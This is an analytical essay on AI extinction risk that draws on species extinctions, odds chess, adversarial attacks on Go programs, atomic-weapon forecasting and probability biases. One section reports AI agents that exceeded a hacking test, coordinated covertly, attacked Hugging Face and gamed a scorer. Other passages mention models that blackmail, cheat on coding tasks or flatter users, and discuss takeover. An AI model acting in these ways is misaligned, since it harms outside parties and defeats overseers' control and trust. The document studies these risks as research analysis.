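In most of these cases, the means were unlike anything the animals had experienced, but the motive was often familiar, since animals also fight over food and land. People worried about AI have an advantage over the rhino here, because they can already name energy and matter as things a superintelligence would probably want. But the pigeon's history shows that knowing the motive may not help much.

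### What killed most of them

Most extinctions in the past five centuries were unlike the rhino's. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that species introduced by humans contributed to 261 of 782 animal extinctions (33 percent) and 39 of 153 plant extinctions (25 percent). They were the most frequent cause in both groups, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture. The shares for different causes overlap because many species had several causes of decline.

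*Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions at the Species and Subspecies* links invasive species to the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies, mostly through predation. It counts 117 cases of predation, 31 of habitat damage, 29 of disease and only 6 of competition.

Kristen Saban and John Wiens at the University of Arizona studied 912 extinctions since 1500 and found that invasive species were the most frequent cause on islands, while habitat loss mattered most on continents and is now the main threat (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). In 2016, biologists led by Sean Maxwell examined more than 8,000 threatened or near-threatened species and found that hunting, fishing, logging and other harvesting affected 72 percent of them, farming 62 percent, and invasive species and disease 26 percent.

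The claim that humans didn't mean to do it is therefore usually right about extinction, but people often did mean to kill the animals. Sailors did not intend their rats to kill anything. Poachers meant to kill each rhino, but would have been better off if rhinos had not run out. Sometimes people did want a whole species gone. The Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. People destroyed the thylacine because it got in their way, and humans would similarly be in a superintelligence's way if they tried to switch it off.

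The most frequent cause of past extinctions, introduced predators such as rats that eat eggs, has only a loose parallel in AI, because a superintelligence would not eat people. Its factories and waste heat would be closer to habitat loss, which kills more slowly and, on continents, has so far left many species alive in reduced numbers.

### Prey that do not recognise a predator

Biologists call an animal naive if it has no experience of a predator and so fails to recognise it or responds badly. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001), in *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey*, studied moose in parts of North America and Scandinavia where wolves and bears had recently returned after 50 to 130 years. The paper compares these moose to the Ice Age animals that met human hunters for the first time.

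The researchers played wolf howls and coyote calls to the moose and exposed them to the scent of wolves and grizzly bears. Moose in predator-free areas were six times less likely to recognise these cues than moose in Alaska, where the predators had never left, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Yellowstone moose have lost some spring in their step* (2001). In Scandinavia, bears killed adult moose with no experience of predators at unusually high rates. But mothers near Yellowstone that had lost calves became five times more sensitive to wolf calls. Berger and his colleagues concluded that moose can adjust within a single generation, and that fears of local extinction were unfounded.

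Sand, Wikenros and colleagues (2006) found no such learning in Sweden and Norway. In *Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation*, they followed tracks in the snow and analysed 122 wolf attacks on moose. In the attacks where the researchers could count the moose, wolves killed 14 of 54, or 26 percent, two to ten times the rate in North American studies. The wolves succeeded as often in territories they had held for up to 21 years as in new ones. But only 11 of the attacks came from territories at least ten years old, so the moose might have been learning too slowly for the data to show it.

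Sand and colleagues' explanation is that human hunters had in effect bred out the behaviour that protects Scandinavian moose from wolves. A moose's best defence against wolves is to stand and fight. For more than a century, hunters there had used dogs that hold a moose in place by barking until somebody shoots it, so the moose that stood their ground were the ones that died. When researchers caught newborn calves, the mother stayed close by on only 3 of 131 occasions.

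Whether a species can learn from a first loss therefore depends on the kind of loss. A moose that loses a calf to wolves survives, hears wolves again and can have another calf. If an AI caused a disaster that killed thousands of people, the rest could learn from it much faster than moose do, because people can learn from deaths they only read about. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, and after a successful AI takeover people might be unable to use what they learned. The example of the Scandinavian moose suggests that people could also make matters worse by responding to AI with habits that worked against human criminals or ordinary software faults.

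Recognising the danger may also not be enough. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* distinguishes four kinds of naivety. Prey may fail to recognise a predator, recognise it but respond ineffectively, respond well but lose to superior tactics, or respond so strongly that they harm themselves, for example by hiding when they should be feeding. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control of established invasive* reports that island foxes in California changed their active hours soon after golden eagles arrived, but the eagles continued to reduce their numbers. People could likewise understand exactly what a superintelligence was doing and still fail to protect themselves.

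Moose are also an easy case, because their ancestors had long lived with wolves and bears and the old defences were still partly there. Berger (2007), in *Carnivore repatriation and holarctic prey*, cautioned that such findings might not apply to predators from elsewhere. A superintelligence would be completely new. The best example of animals coping with something new is Africa, where large mammals evolved alongside humans and fared much better than those on other continents. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this as a reason for hope for people who develop together with AI. The African animals had perhaps two million years to adapt to hunters who improved very slowly, and AI is unlikely to develop slowly enough to give people a similar chance.

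### The species that survived

Most species have so far survived humans. The Red List covered 175,909 species in July 2026 and listed 951 of them, about 0.5 percent, as extinct, including 83 that survive only in captivity or cultivation, according to ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las* (2026). More than half of the species covered were classed as least concern, though about 28 percent were threatened. The count mostly leaves out Ice Age extinctions, and biologists have assessed only a small share of the world's known species.

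Extinction is also rare among genera, which are groups of closely related species. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 of the 22,760 assessed genera had died out since 1500. Of these, 76 percent lived only on islands, which have about 20 percent of species. *Scientists’ warning*, a review of island biodiversity, gives a similar share for species and puts an island species' risk at 12 times that of a continental one. This ratio follows if islands have 20 percent of species and 75 percent of extinctions, since (0.75/0.20)/(0.25/0.80) = 12.

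Island animals died out largely because they had nowhere to go when something new arrived. Humans are so widespread that they look much more like a continental species, but they would be in a similar position to island animals if they faced a machine civilisation that could reach the asteroids, because they would have nowhere to go beyond Earth.

Some animals thrive beside people. Rats, crows and feral pigeons live off human waste, and people keep tens of billions of chickens. Chickens are a discouraging example, since farmers control nearly everything about their lives and kill most of them within weeks. Humans spare other animals because they like them or have come to regret killing them. Euronews' *‘Conservation works’* (2026) reports that the sei whale and the Arabian oryx have rebounded. The oryx disappeared from the wild in 1972, and people reintroduced it from captive herds. Saban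 and Wiens found that extinction rates peaked about a century ago, and Wiens partly credits conservation for the decline since then.

Such a rescue can be limited, as it was for the numbat, a small Australian marsupial. Introduced cats and foxes had reduced the species to about 300 animals. Conservationists raised that to between 2,000 and 3,000, enough for the IUCN to move it from endangered to near threatened, but it still occupies only 0.04 percent of its former range. If humans recovered to the same degree, they would have avoided extinction but lost nearly all of Earth.

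Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* offers a more general reason for hope. New forms of life usually create new ways of living without eliminating all the old ones. Bacteria, for example, are still everywhere even though animals and plants evolved long ago. But bacteria are tiny, breed within hours and can live inside animals and plants, none of which is true of humans. An AI also wouldn't need the oxygen people breathe, so it would have little reason to preserve it.

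### Turning the record into a rate

A reference class is a set of past events similar enough to a new one that their frequency can serve as a first estimate of its probability. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff uses several reference classes to estimate the risk from superhuman AI. He gives most weight to the arrival of a newly intelligent species, and asks what share of other species it wipes out.

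Humans are the obvious example, but he worries that they are exceptional, because the other great apes are also intelligent and he knows of no extinction they have caused. He therefore also divides the human figures by 8, the number of great ape species, and by 450, roughly the number of primate species.

| Share of species lost | Humans alone | Average great ape species | Average primate species |
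|---|---|---|---|
| Large Ice Age animals, soon after humans arrived | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, same period | 34% | 4% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

His highest figure, 67 percent, is the share of genera of large animals that disappeared after humans arrived. His lowest, zero, is the effect that introducing a plant-eating mammal has on island birds. Introducing a predatory mammal raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. He also has to guess how fast an AI would act, and he gives half the weight to the possibility that it would be as slow as a biological species and cause practically no extinctions in its first fifty years. The weighted average for those fifty years is 6.7 percent in his summary and 8.2 percent in his detailed calculation.

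After adding other reference classes, such as past inventions, asteroids and defective products, he estimates the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The averages run from 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on how he combines the classes. His estimates of how much of humanity's present resources AI would control are much higher, from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. The record of other species also gives more reason to expect AI to take control than to expect it to kill everyone.

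I would put little weight on the exact numbers. Using humans rather than the average primate changes the answer by a factor of 450, and that choice depends on what one thinks a superintelligence would resemble. The column for humans seems by far the closest match, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at science and engineering. But one species can't establish a rate. The share of species lost is also the risk to a species picked at random, and humans differ from most species in ways that affect their risk. They are large and breed slowly, like the animals that did worst, but are far more numerous and widespread than any of those were.

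Freitas-Groff considers the objection that disease, hunting and overharvesting might have no equivalent in AI. He answers that all three are ways a species expands without regard for its neighbours, as an AI might. That is a good reason to take past extinctions seriously, but it doesn't justify applying the past extinction rate to AI, because the rate depends heavily on whether the newcomer brings rats or builds cities.

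### Where the comparison fails

Richards and colleagues don't think intelligence decides which species die out. They give the example of the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when spreading land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They know of no species apart from humans that has wiped out a less intelligent one. They also object that AI still depends on people.

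One published reply accepts that intelligence has rarely mattered in the history of life, but argues that this is because the gaps in intelligence between species were small. Humans only slightly cleverer than rhinos could never have endangered them. The reply also stresses that AI depends on people only for now, since competing governments have reasons to give it more and more control over infrastructure.

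The reply is persuasive on both points, but one species over the last 100,000 years is thin evidence for a law about intelligence. The Devonian plants also support the opposing view more than Richards and colleagues allow. They had no goals or hostility, and they killed by changing the air that everything else depended on. If growth alone can cause extinctions, an AI would not need to outwit anyone to cause one incidentally.

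It is also unclear what kind of intelligence gives a species control. AI Impacts points out that elephants are far cleverer than moths but don't dominate them, and Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. Human dominance may rest less on individual minds than on culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on. Humans had brains of roughly modern size for more than 200,000 years before they built a city, and a leopard can still kill a person who is alone in a forest. If so, a brilliant AI without tools, allies or a power supply might control very little. But AI would not have to build a culture from nothing, since language models already learn from human writing and copies of a model can share what they learn much faster than people can.

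Humans can also think about minds unlike their own, which dodos could not, and people have written whole books about what a superintelligence might want. This ability is an advantage, as the rhinos without horns show, but it did not save the Neanderthals. They made tools, hunted in groups and could presumably see that modern humans wanted the same game, yet they disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans are the last of perhaps a dozen humanlike species. Researchers still dispute how far modern humans caused the Neanderthals' disappearance, since Neanderthals were few, faced a harsh climate and interbred with modern humans.

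The largest difference is that people design AI, whereas rhinos had no influence on how humans developed. Developers choose what a system learns from, test it and can decide not to build it. Freitas-Groff thinks this might make his species figures too high, although a superintelligence's abilities might make them too low. People have shaped other minds before by breeding wolves into dogs over thousands of years, and they mostly got the temperament they selected for. But the breeders were always more intelligent than the dogs and could get rid of aggressive ones.

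## How well people have foreseen the methods of stronger opponents

People have made predictions about stronger opponents, and records from chess, Go, weapons research and tests of AI agents show how those predictions turned out. There is no such record for the dodo, which could not write down what it expected sailors to do.

### Chess with a piece missing

An AI trying to take over would start with fewer resources than its opponents. Chess players can test how much this matters by playing at odds, which means the stronger side starts the game without one of its pieces. Volunteers on the open-source program Leela Chess Zero have built versions that give odds to very strong humans.

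The scores below come from Leela Chess Zero's own reports, *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, posted the results in both threads. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2,500, and international masters, one title below, around 2,400.

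| Piece missing | Time for each human | Human opponent and rating | Score, program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, 2,473 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, about 2,500 | 15–3 |
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, about 2,800 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, average 2,166 | 22–9 |
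| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura, about 2,800 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen, in return for one knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, over 2,700 in fast chess | 14–20 |

An extra piece makes up for a very large gap in skill when the weaker player has plenty of time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its program would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 if it started without a rook, and with one rated about 2,600 if it started without a knight. Under the standard formula, a player rated 2,400 would average about one point in 1,800 games against a program rated 3,700 if both started with all their pieces. The extra rook raises that to one point in two games. The program used only a second or two per move and may be weaker than 3,700 at that speed, so the rook is probably worth somewhat less than these figures imply.

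The handicap helps humans much less when they have to hurry. In fast games at rook odds, the program won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty. Leela Chess Zero compares these with the slow games in Jerusalem and estimates that the humans played about 600 rating points worse in the fast ones. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would in effect make them play fast chess, unless something it couldn't speed up, such as building factories or growing cells, slowed the contest.

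Strong players misjudged how much of a handicap they needed. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), by Leela Chess Zero, reports that the grandmaster David Navara won a knight-odds match against Leela in March 2024, with six wins, two draws and two losses. The developers then trained a network specifically for playing with a piece missing. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won one game, drew seven and lost six. Nakamura, who had already lost 14–2 at knight odds, expected rook odds to help him more than they did.

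The program's general method is well known. It avoids even trades and keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. The people who beat it in Jerusalem simplified into endgames they knew how to win. But players who knew the method still had to find the right moves. Nobody there won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, measured by comparing a player's moves with a chess engine's, and some lost with as much as 92 percent.

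Practice helped Xiong, who had a losing record on his first day and said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had been useful. He could use what he learned from one game in the next, as a moose can use what it learned from losing a calf to protect later ones. Players in his challenge could also get draws fairly easily, because the program would usually repeat moves while it was still far behind. A person who only needed to avoid losing could therefore do better than the scores suggest. Humanity might also be content with a draw, but a real conflict has no rule that ends it when the same position occurs three times.

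The program had also practiced. By December 2025, its odds versions had played more than a million games. The ordinary version, though far better than any human at normal chess, had lost to Navara. An AI attempting a takeover couldn't rehearse against real governments a million times. It might use simulations, but it would have to rely on their accuracy.

### A bad strategy that beat superhuman Go programs

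Stronger players can also fail to foresee what weaker ones will do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played at settings well above human strength.

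The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

People could copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same trick against several other leading programs.

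But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019. The researchers found it with a machine search that used about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's training.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary then stopped winning, but further training brought its win rate back up to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computing that had gone into the defence.
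- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new adversary still won 81 percent of games when the defender had 512 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches before playing, but only 4 percent when it had 4,096. Another won 42 percent even at 65,536.
- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. It lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained adversary.

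Nearly all the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. A person who understands one version can easily deal with the others, but the programs still lost to the next variation after training on many examples. Knowing the type of attack helped only as far as the defender understood why it worked. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, so the list of types had been incomplete too.

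These games give some reason to hope that a superintelligence would have weaknesses people could exploit. But the attackers could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and losing thousands of games would only use up computing time. Developers could study a stored copy of an AI in the same way before it gained power. Once it had power, the AI could change itself, and people might not get a second attempt.

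### Atomic weapons before Hiroshima

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a good reason. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and since nearly all the protons missed, the process used far more energy than it released.

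The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and was annoyed. He later recalled thinking of the answer soon afterwards, while crossing a London street. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel them. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. After about eighty doublings, the reaction would have split as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

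Rutherford was right about protons, but they were the only method he could picture, and he wrongly concluded that no other would work. He may have been less certain in private, since he reportedly told a senior British official that the government should keep an eye on the subject.

Other people had foreseen atomic weapons much earlier, though with less detail.

| Year | Forecaster | What they foresaw | What they missed or got wrong | Years before Hiroshima |
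|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Frederick Soddy, chemist | A weapon that used the energy in atoms and could destroy the Earth | Any way to release the energy | 41 |
| 1914 | H. G. Wells, novelist | Atomic bombs dropped on cities from aircraft | His bombs go on exploding for weeks | 31 |
| 1934 | Leo Szilard | A chain reaction carried by neutrons, which could cause an explosion | Which element would sustain it | 11 |
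| 1939 | Albert Einstein and Szilard, in a letter to President Roosevelt | A uranium bomb able to destroy a port | They thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft | 6 |
| 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in Britain | A bomb made from a rare form of uranium, light enough to drop | They suggested about a kilogram of it; the Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium | 5 |

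The early forecasters knew that the energy existed. Soddy had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, and in 1903 they estimated that radioactive change released at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical reaction. Wells got the idea from Soddy's popular book on radium and dedicated his novel, *The World Set Free*, to it. Neither Soddy nor Wells knew how anyone would release the energy, but they could still predict roughly what it could do.

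Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before Rutherford's speech. He also knew about the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, and about chain reactions in chemistry. He still couldn't name the right material with confidence, because nobody discovered until the end of 1938 that uranium atoms split.

The forecasts became more exact as the bomb came closer, but the most exact one was secret, and a weaker party usually has to rely on the less detailed public ones. Japan's experience is probably the closest historical parallel. Between 1942 and 1943, a committee of physicists advising its navy concluded that an atomic bomb was possible but that even the United States would probably struggle to build one during the war. They understood the physics but underestimated what their opponent could do with it. German physicists held by the British at Farm Hall, a country house, made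 a similar mistake. They had worked on uranium themselves, but some at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima.

This selection of forecasts is flattering because people remember the ones that came true. Wells himself wrote in 1901 that his imagination "refuses to see any sort of submarine doing anything but suffocate its crew" and sink. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in about an hour and a half. Nobody has counted the weapons that writers predicted and no one ever built, so we can't tell from these cases how often such predictions succeed. They do show that such foresight is possible, and that eminent experts can lack it.

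### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents from OpenAI went beyond what the test allowed and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days on tricking its automatic scorer into accepting cheats, so they seem to have been aiming for a good score.

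Researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour long before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, warned that AI systems would find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Bostrom had argued in 2012 that agents would seek useful means whatever their final goals were. But neither described separate agents joining up to attack an outside company in order to fool a scorer. OpenAI's o1-preview had already gone around a broken hacking test in 2024, on a much smaller scale.

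Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argued in 2022 that AI systems might learn to pursue high scores by means their trainers never intended. Yet she titled her account of the July attack *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) and called it an "absolutely wild incident". She may have been surprised by the attack's timing or scale rather than its form, so her surprise doesn't prove that the form was unforeseeable. But it suggests that an expert can predict the motive and still be unprepared for the event.

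Working out why AI agents behaved as they did takes time, even in hindsight. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. That estimate is for agents whose developer can inspect their records and switch them off.

### How far the pattern reaches

People have often foreseen a stronger opponent's aims and the broad type of method it would use, but seldom the specific method. This pattern is clearest in chess, where the rules set the aim. In Go and in war, people or programs sometimes failed to foresee the type of method as well. Those who got the type right had either met the method before or knew the relevant science.

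Both conditions might fail against a superintelligence. Nobody has met one, and a first defeat could be final. A superintelligence might also use science that people don't have. In 1890, six years before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity, the best physicist alive couldn't have put an atomic bomb on a list of ways to destroy a city, even in Soddy's vague form. People know far more physics today, so perhaps less is missing from their lists, but they can't measure how much is still missing.

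The chess scores are even harder to apply to a conflict with a superintelligence. They show roughly what a rook is worth to a player rated 2,400, but nobody knows how many rooks armies, factories and control of the power supply would be worth, or how far above humans a superintelligence would be. The scores support the more limited conclusion that a large enough advantage can beat much greater skill, and that people are likely to underestimate how large it has to be.

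Forecasts from science are more useful, because physical limits apply to a superintelligence too. Someone who knows how much energy sunlight or uranium contains can say roughly what an AI could do with it, as Soddy did for radium, without knowing what machine it would build. But Soddy's warning came 41 years before the weapon, partly because humans had to do all the research needed to build it. Szilard's patent came 11 years before Hiroshima. If AIs did the work that followed the patent ten times faster, people would have about a year between learning the principle and facing the bomb, and only if the AIs published the principle.

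## Whether a risk without a known mechanism should be believed

Nobody has described a route by which a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. RAND looked for one and came closest with greenhouse gases, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the story in their book isn't a prediction. Anyone judging how much to worry has to decide how reassuring the lack of such a route is.

Some people think the lack of a known mechanism for human extinction should reassure us a good deal. They argue that extinction needs a physical cause, and that capable people's failure to find one suggests there may be none. Others think the lack of a known mechanism should hardly matter, because people facing a far more capable opponent couldn't say how they would lose even if they were certain to.

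Failing to find a danger is good evidence that there is none only if the search would probably have found it. Astronomers have found over nine in ten of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those is due to hit Earth in the next century, so people can be fairly relaxed about asteroids of that size. A beginner playing the chess engine Stockfish shouldn't be reassured that she can't see how it would beat her, because she wouldn't see how even if she were about to lose.

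### How far the estimate should fall

Let p be someone's probability that AI causes extinction, and let s be the share of that risk that comes from routes people have named. If tests show that none of the named routes could work, the new probability is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose the probability of extinction, p, is 10 percent, and the share of that risk from named routes, s, is 60 percent. Named routes then account for 6 percentage points and unnamed ones for 4. If tests rule out the named routes, the remaining possibilities, including survival, had a combined probability of 94 percent, so the risk of extinction becomes 0.04/0.94, or about 4.3 percent. If named routes made up only a tenth of the original risk, ruling them out would leave 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1 percent.

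| Share of the risk in named routes | Left of a 10% risk | Left of a 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 89% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 78% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 8% |

Two people can both initially put the risk of extinction at 10 percent, accept the same tests and do the same arithmetic, and still end up at 1 percent and 9 percent. They disagree about s, the share of the risk that comes from the named routes, which nobody can measure. Someone who starts out nearly certain of extinction will barely lower their estimate unless they attribute almost all the risk to those routes.

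Psychologists can't measure s either, but they have studied how people guess at such numbers.

### Why detailed stories persuade too much

A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* how readily people break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

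In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice. The students chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Statistical training helped, but 36 percent of graduate students with several statistics courses still made the error when they rated the two statements.

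Another of their experiments is closer to stories about AI. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of events in the following year. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2 percent. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that causes such a flood, and their average was 3.1 percent.

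That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14 percent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47 percent chance, more than three times as high, that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

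People can make the same mistake with stories about extinction. Each detail a writer adds, such as an engineered virus, a bribed laboratory worker or a date, makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Yudkowsky himself warned about this in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

Vivid stories can also distort public debate. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recall in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that leading biologists drew attention to some remote dangers of combining DNA from different organisms and quickly regretted it. The scariest scenarios got the widest publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

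The results from Istanbul have another possible explanation. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and analysts who read only about a break in relations may not have thought of an invasion. If so, the longer description reminded the other group of a real danger, and 0.14 percent was too low. The comparison shows that the two averages were inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. This explanation doesn't work for Linda, because the students saw both statements together. Some psychologists think people take "probable" in the Linda problem to mean something like "plausible", and the error is much rarer when researchers ask for numbers of people instead of probabilities.

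### Why a missing cause reassures too much

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, and theirs was for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

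Some students and some professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, saw a fault tree with three branches missing. Anyone who noticed the gap should have counted the missing failures under "all other problems".

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
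| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students moved only about 6 of the 39 missing percentage points. The mechanics moved about 16 of 38, still less than half. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

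The figures in the last column come from guesses by other people, 93 students and 13 mechanics who had filled in the full tree. Nobody checked these guesses against repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on which causes they see, but it does not show how often ignition systems fail.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, looked for the reason and found that unlisted causes tend not to come to mind. Ambiguous categories also contribute. For example, people might count a stolen battery as mischief on the full tree but as a battery problem on a tree without a mischief branch.

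A list of routes to extinction could mislead in the same way. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent risk and, like the 29 students, attributes 14 percent of it to unlisted causes when the correct share is 46.8 percent. If tests rule out every listed route, she will think the remaining risk is 1.5 percent when it should be 4.9 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a full tree of AI risks to compare the list with.

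Specialists also miss ways that systems they designed can fail. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire. The designers had meant the plant's five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core to be independent, but the control cables were too close together and the fire damaged all five systems.

Slovic and colleagues also describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the correct height, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range had had that chance and the engineers' errors had been independent, all seven would miss, on average, only once in 128 such exercises.

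### How the wording changes the estimate

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered an explanation that covers much of this evidence. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can lead to different probabilities. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence, s. When people weigh description A against its alternative B, their judged probability of A is

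s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the ways an event could happen tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "AI causes extinction" has a support of 1 and "humans survive" has a support of 9, which gives extinction 10 percent. Without any new evidence, a writer who lists a plague, a poisoned atmosphere and several other routes might raise the support for extinction to 2, and the estimate would rise to 2/11, or 18 percent. Listing ways people might survive, also without new evidence, could double the support for survival and lower the original estimate to 1/19, or 5 percent.

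Scenarios can also make a safety plan look better than it is. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people can easily picture a careful plan succeeding, because each step seems likely, but find it harder to picture the plan failing, because it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. If a plan for controlling an AI depends on ten independent steps that each have a 95 percent chance of working, the plan has about a 40 percent chance of failing.

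A sensible reader would therefore trust a vivid extinction story less than she is inclined to, and would give more weight to "all other problems" after reading a reassuring list. The experiments don't show how large either correction should be for AI.

### The objection that nobody can test the argument

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits whatever happens. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they would have a lot to lose if governments stopped AI development.

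Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, so they ask for testable predictions about weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases in which AI models blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users, and see these as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all of these things too, so the cases fit human motives better.

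Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's good behaviour is poor evidence of good motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would lead people to suspect that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work has poisoned them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people trust the colleague from long experience of other humans, and nobody trained him repeatedly until he offered cookies. But the broader complaint is fair, because if bad behaviour counts for a theory and good behaviour never counts against it, observing current models can't test the theory.

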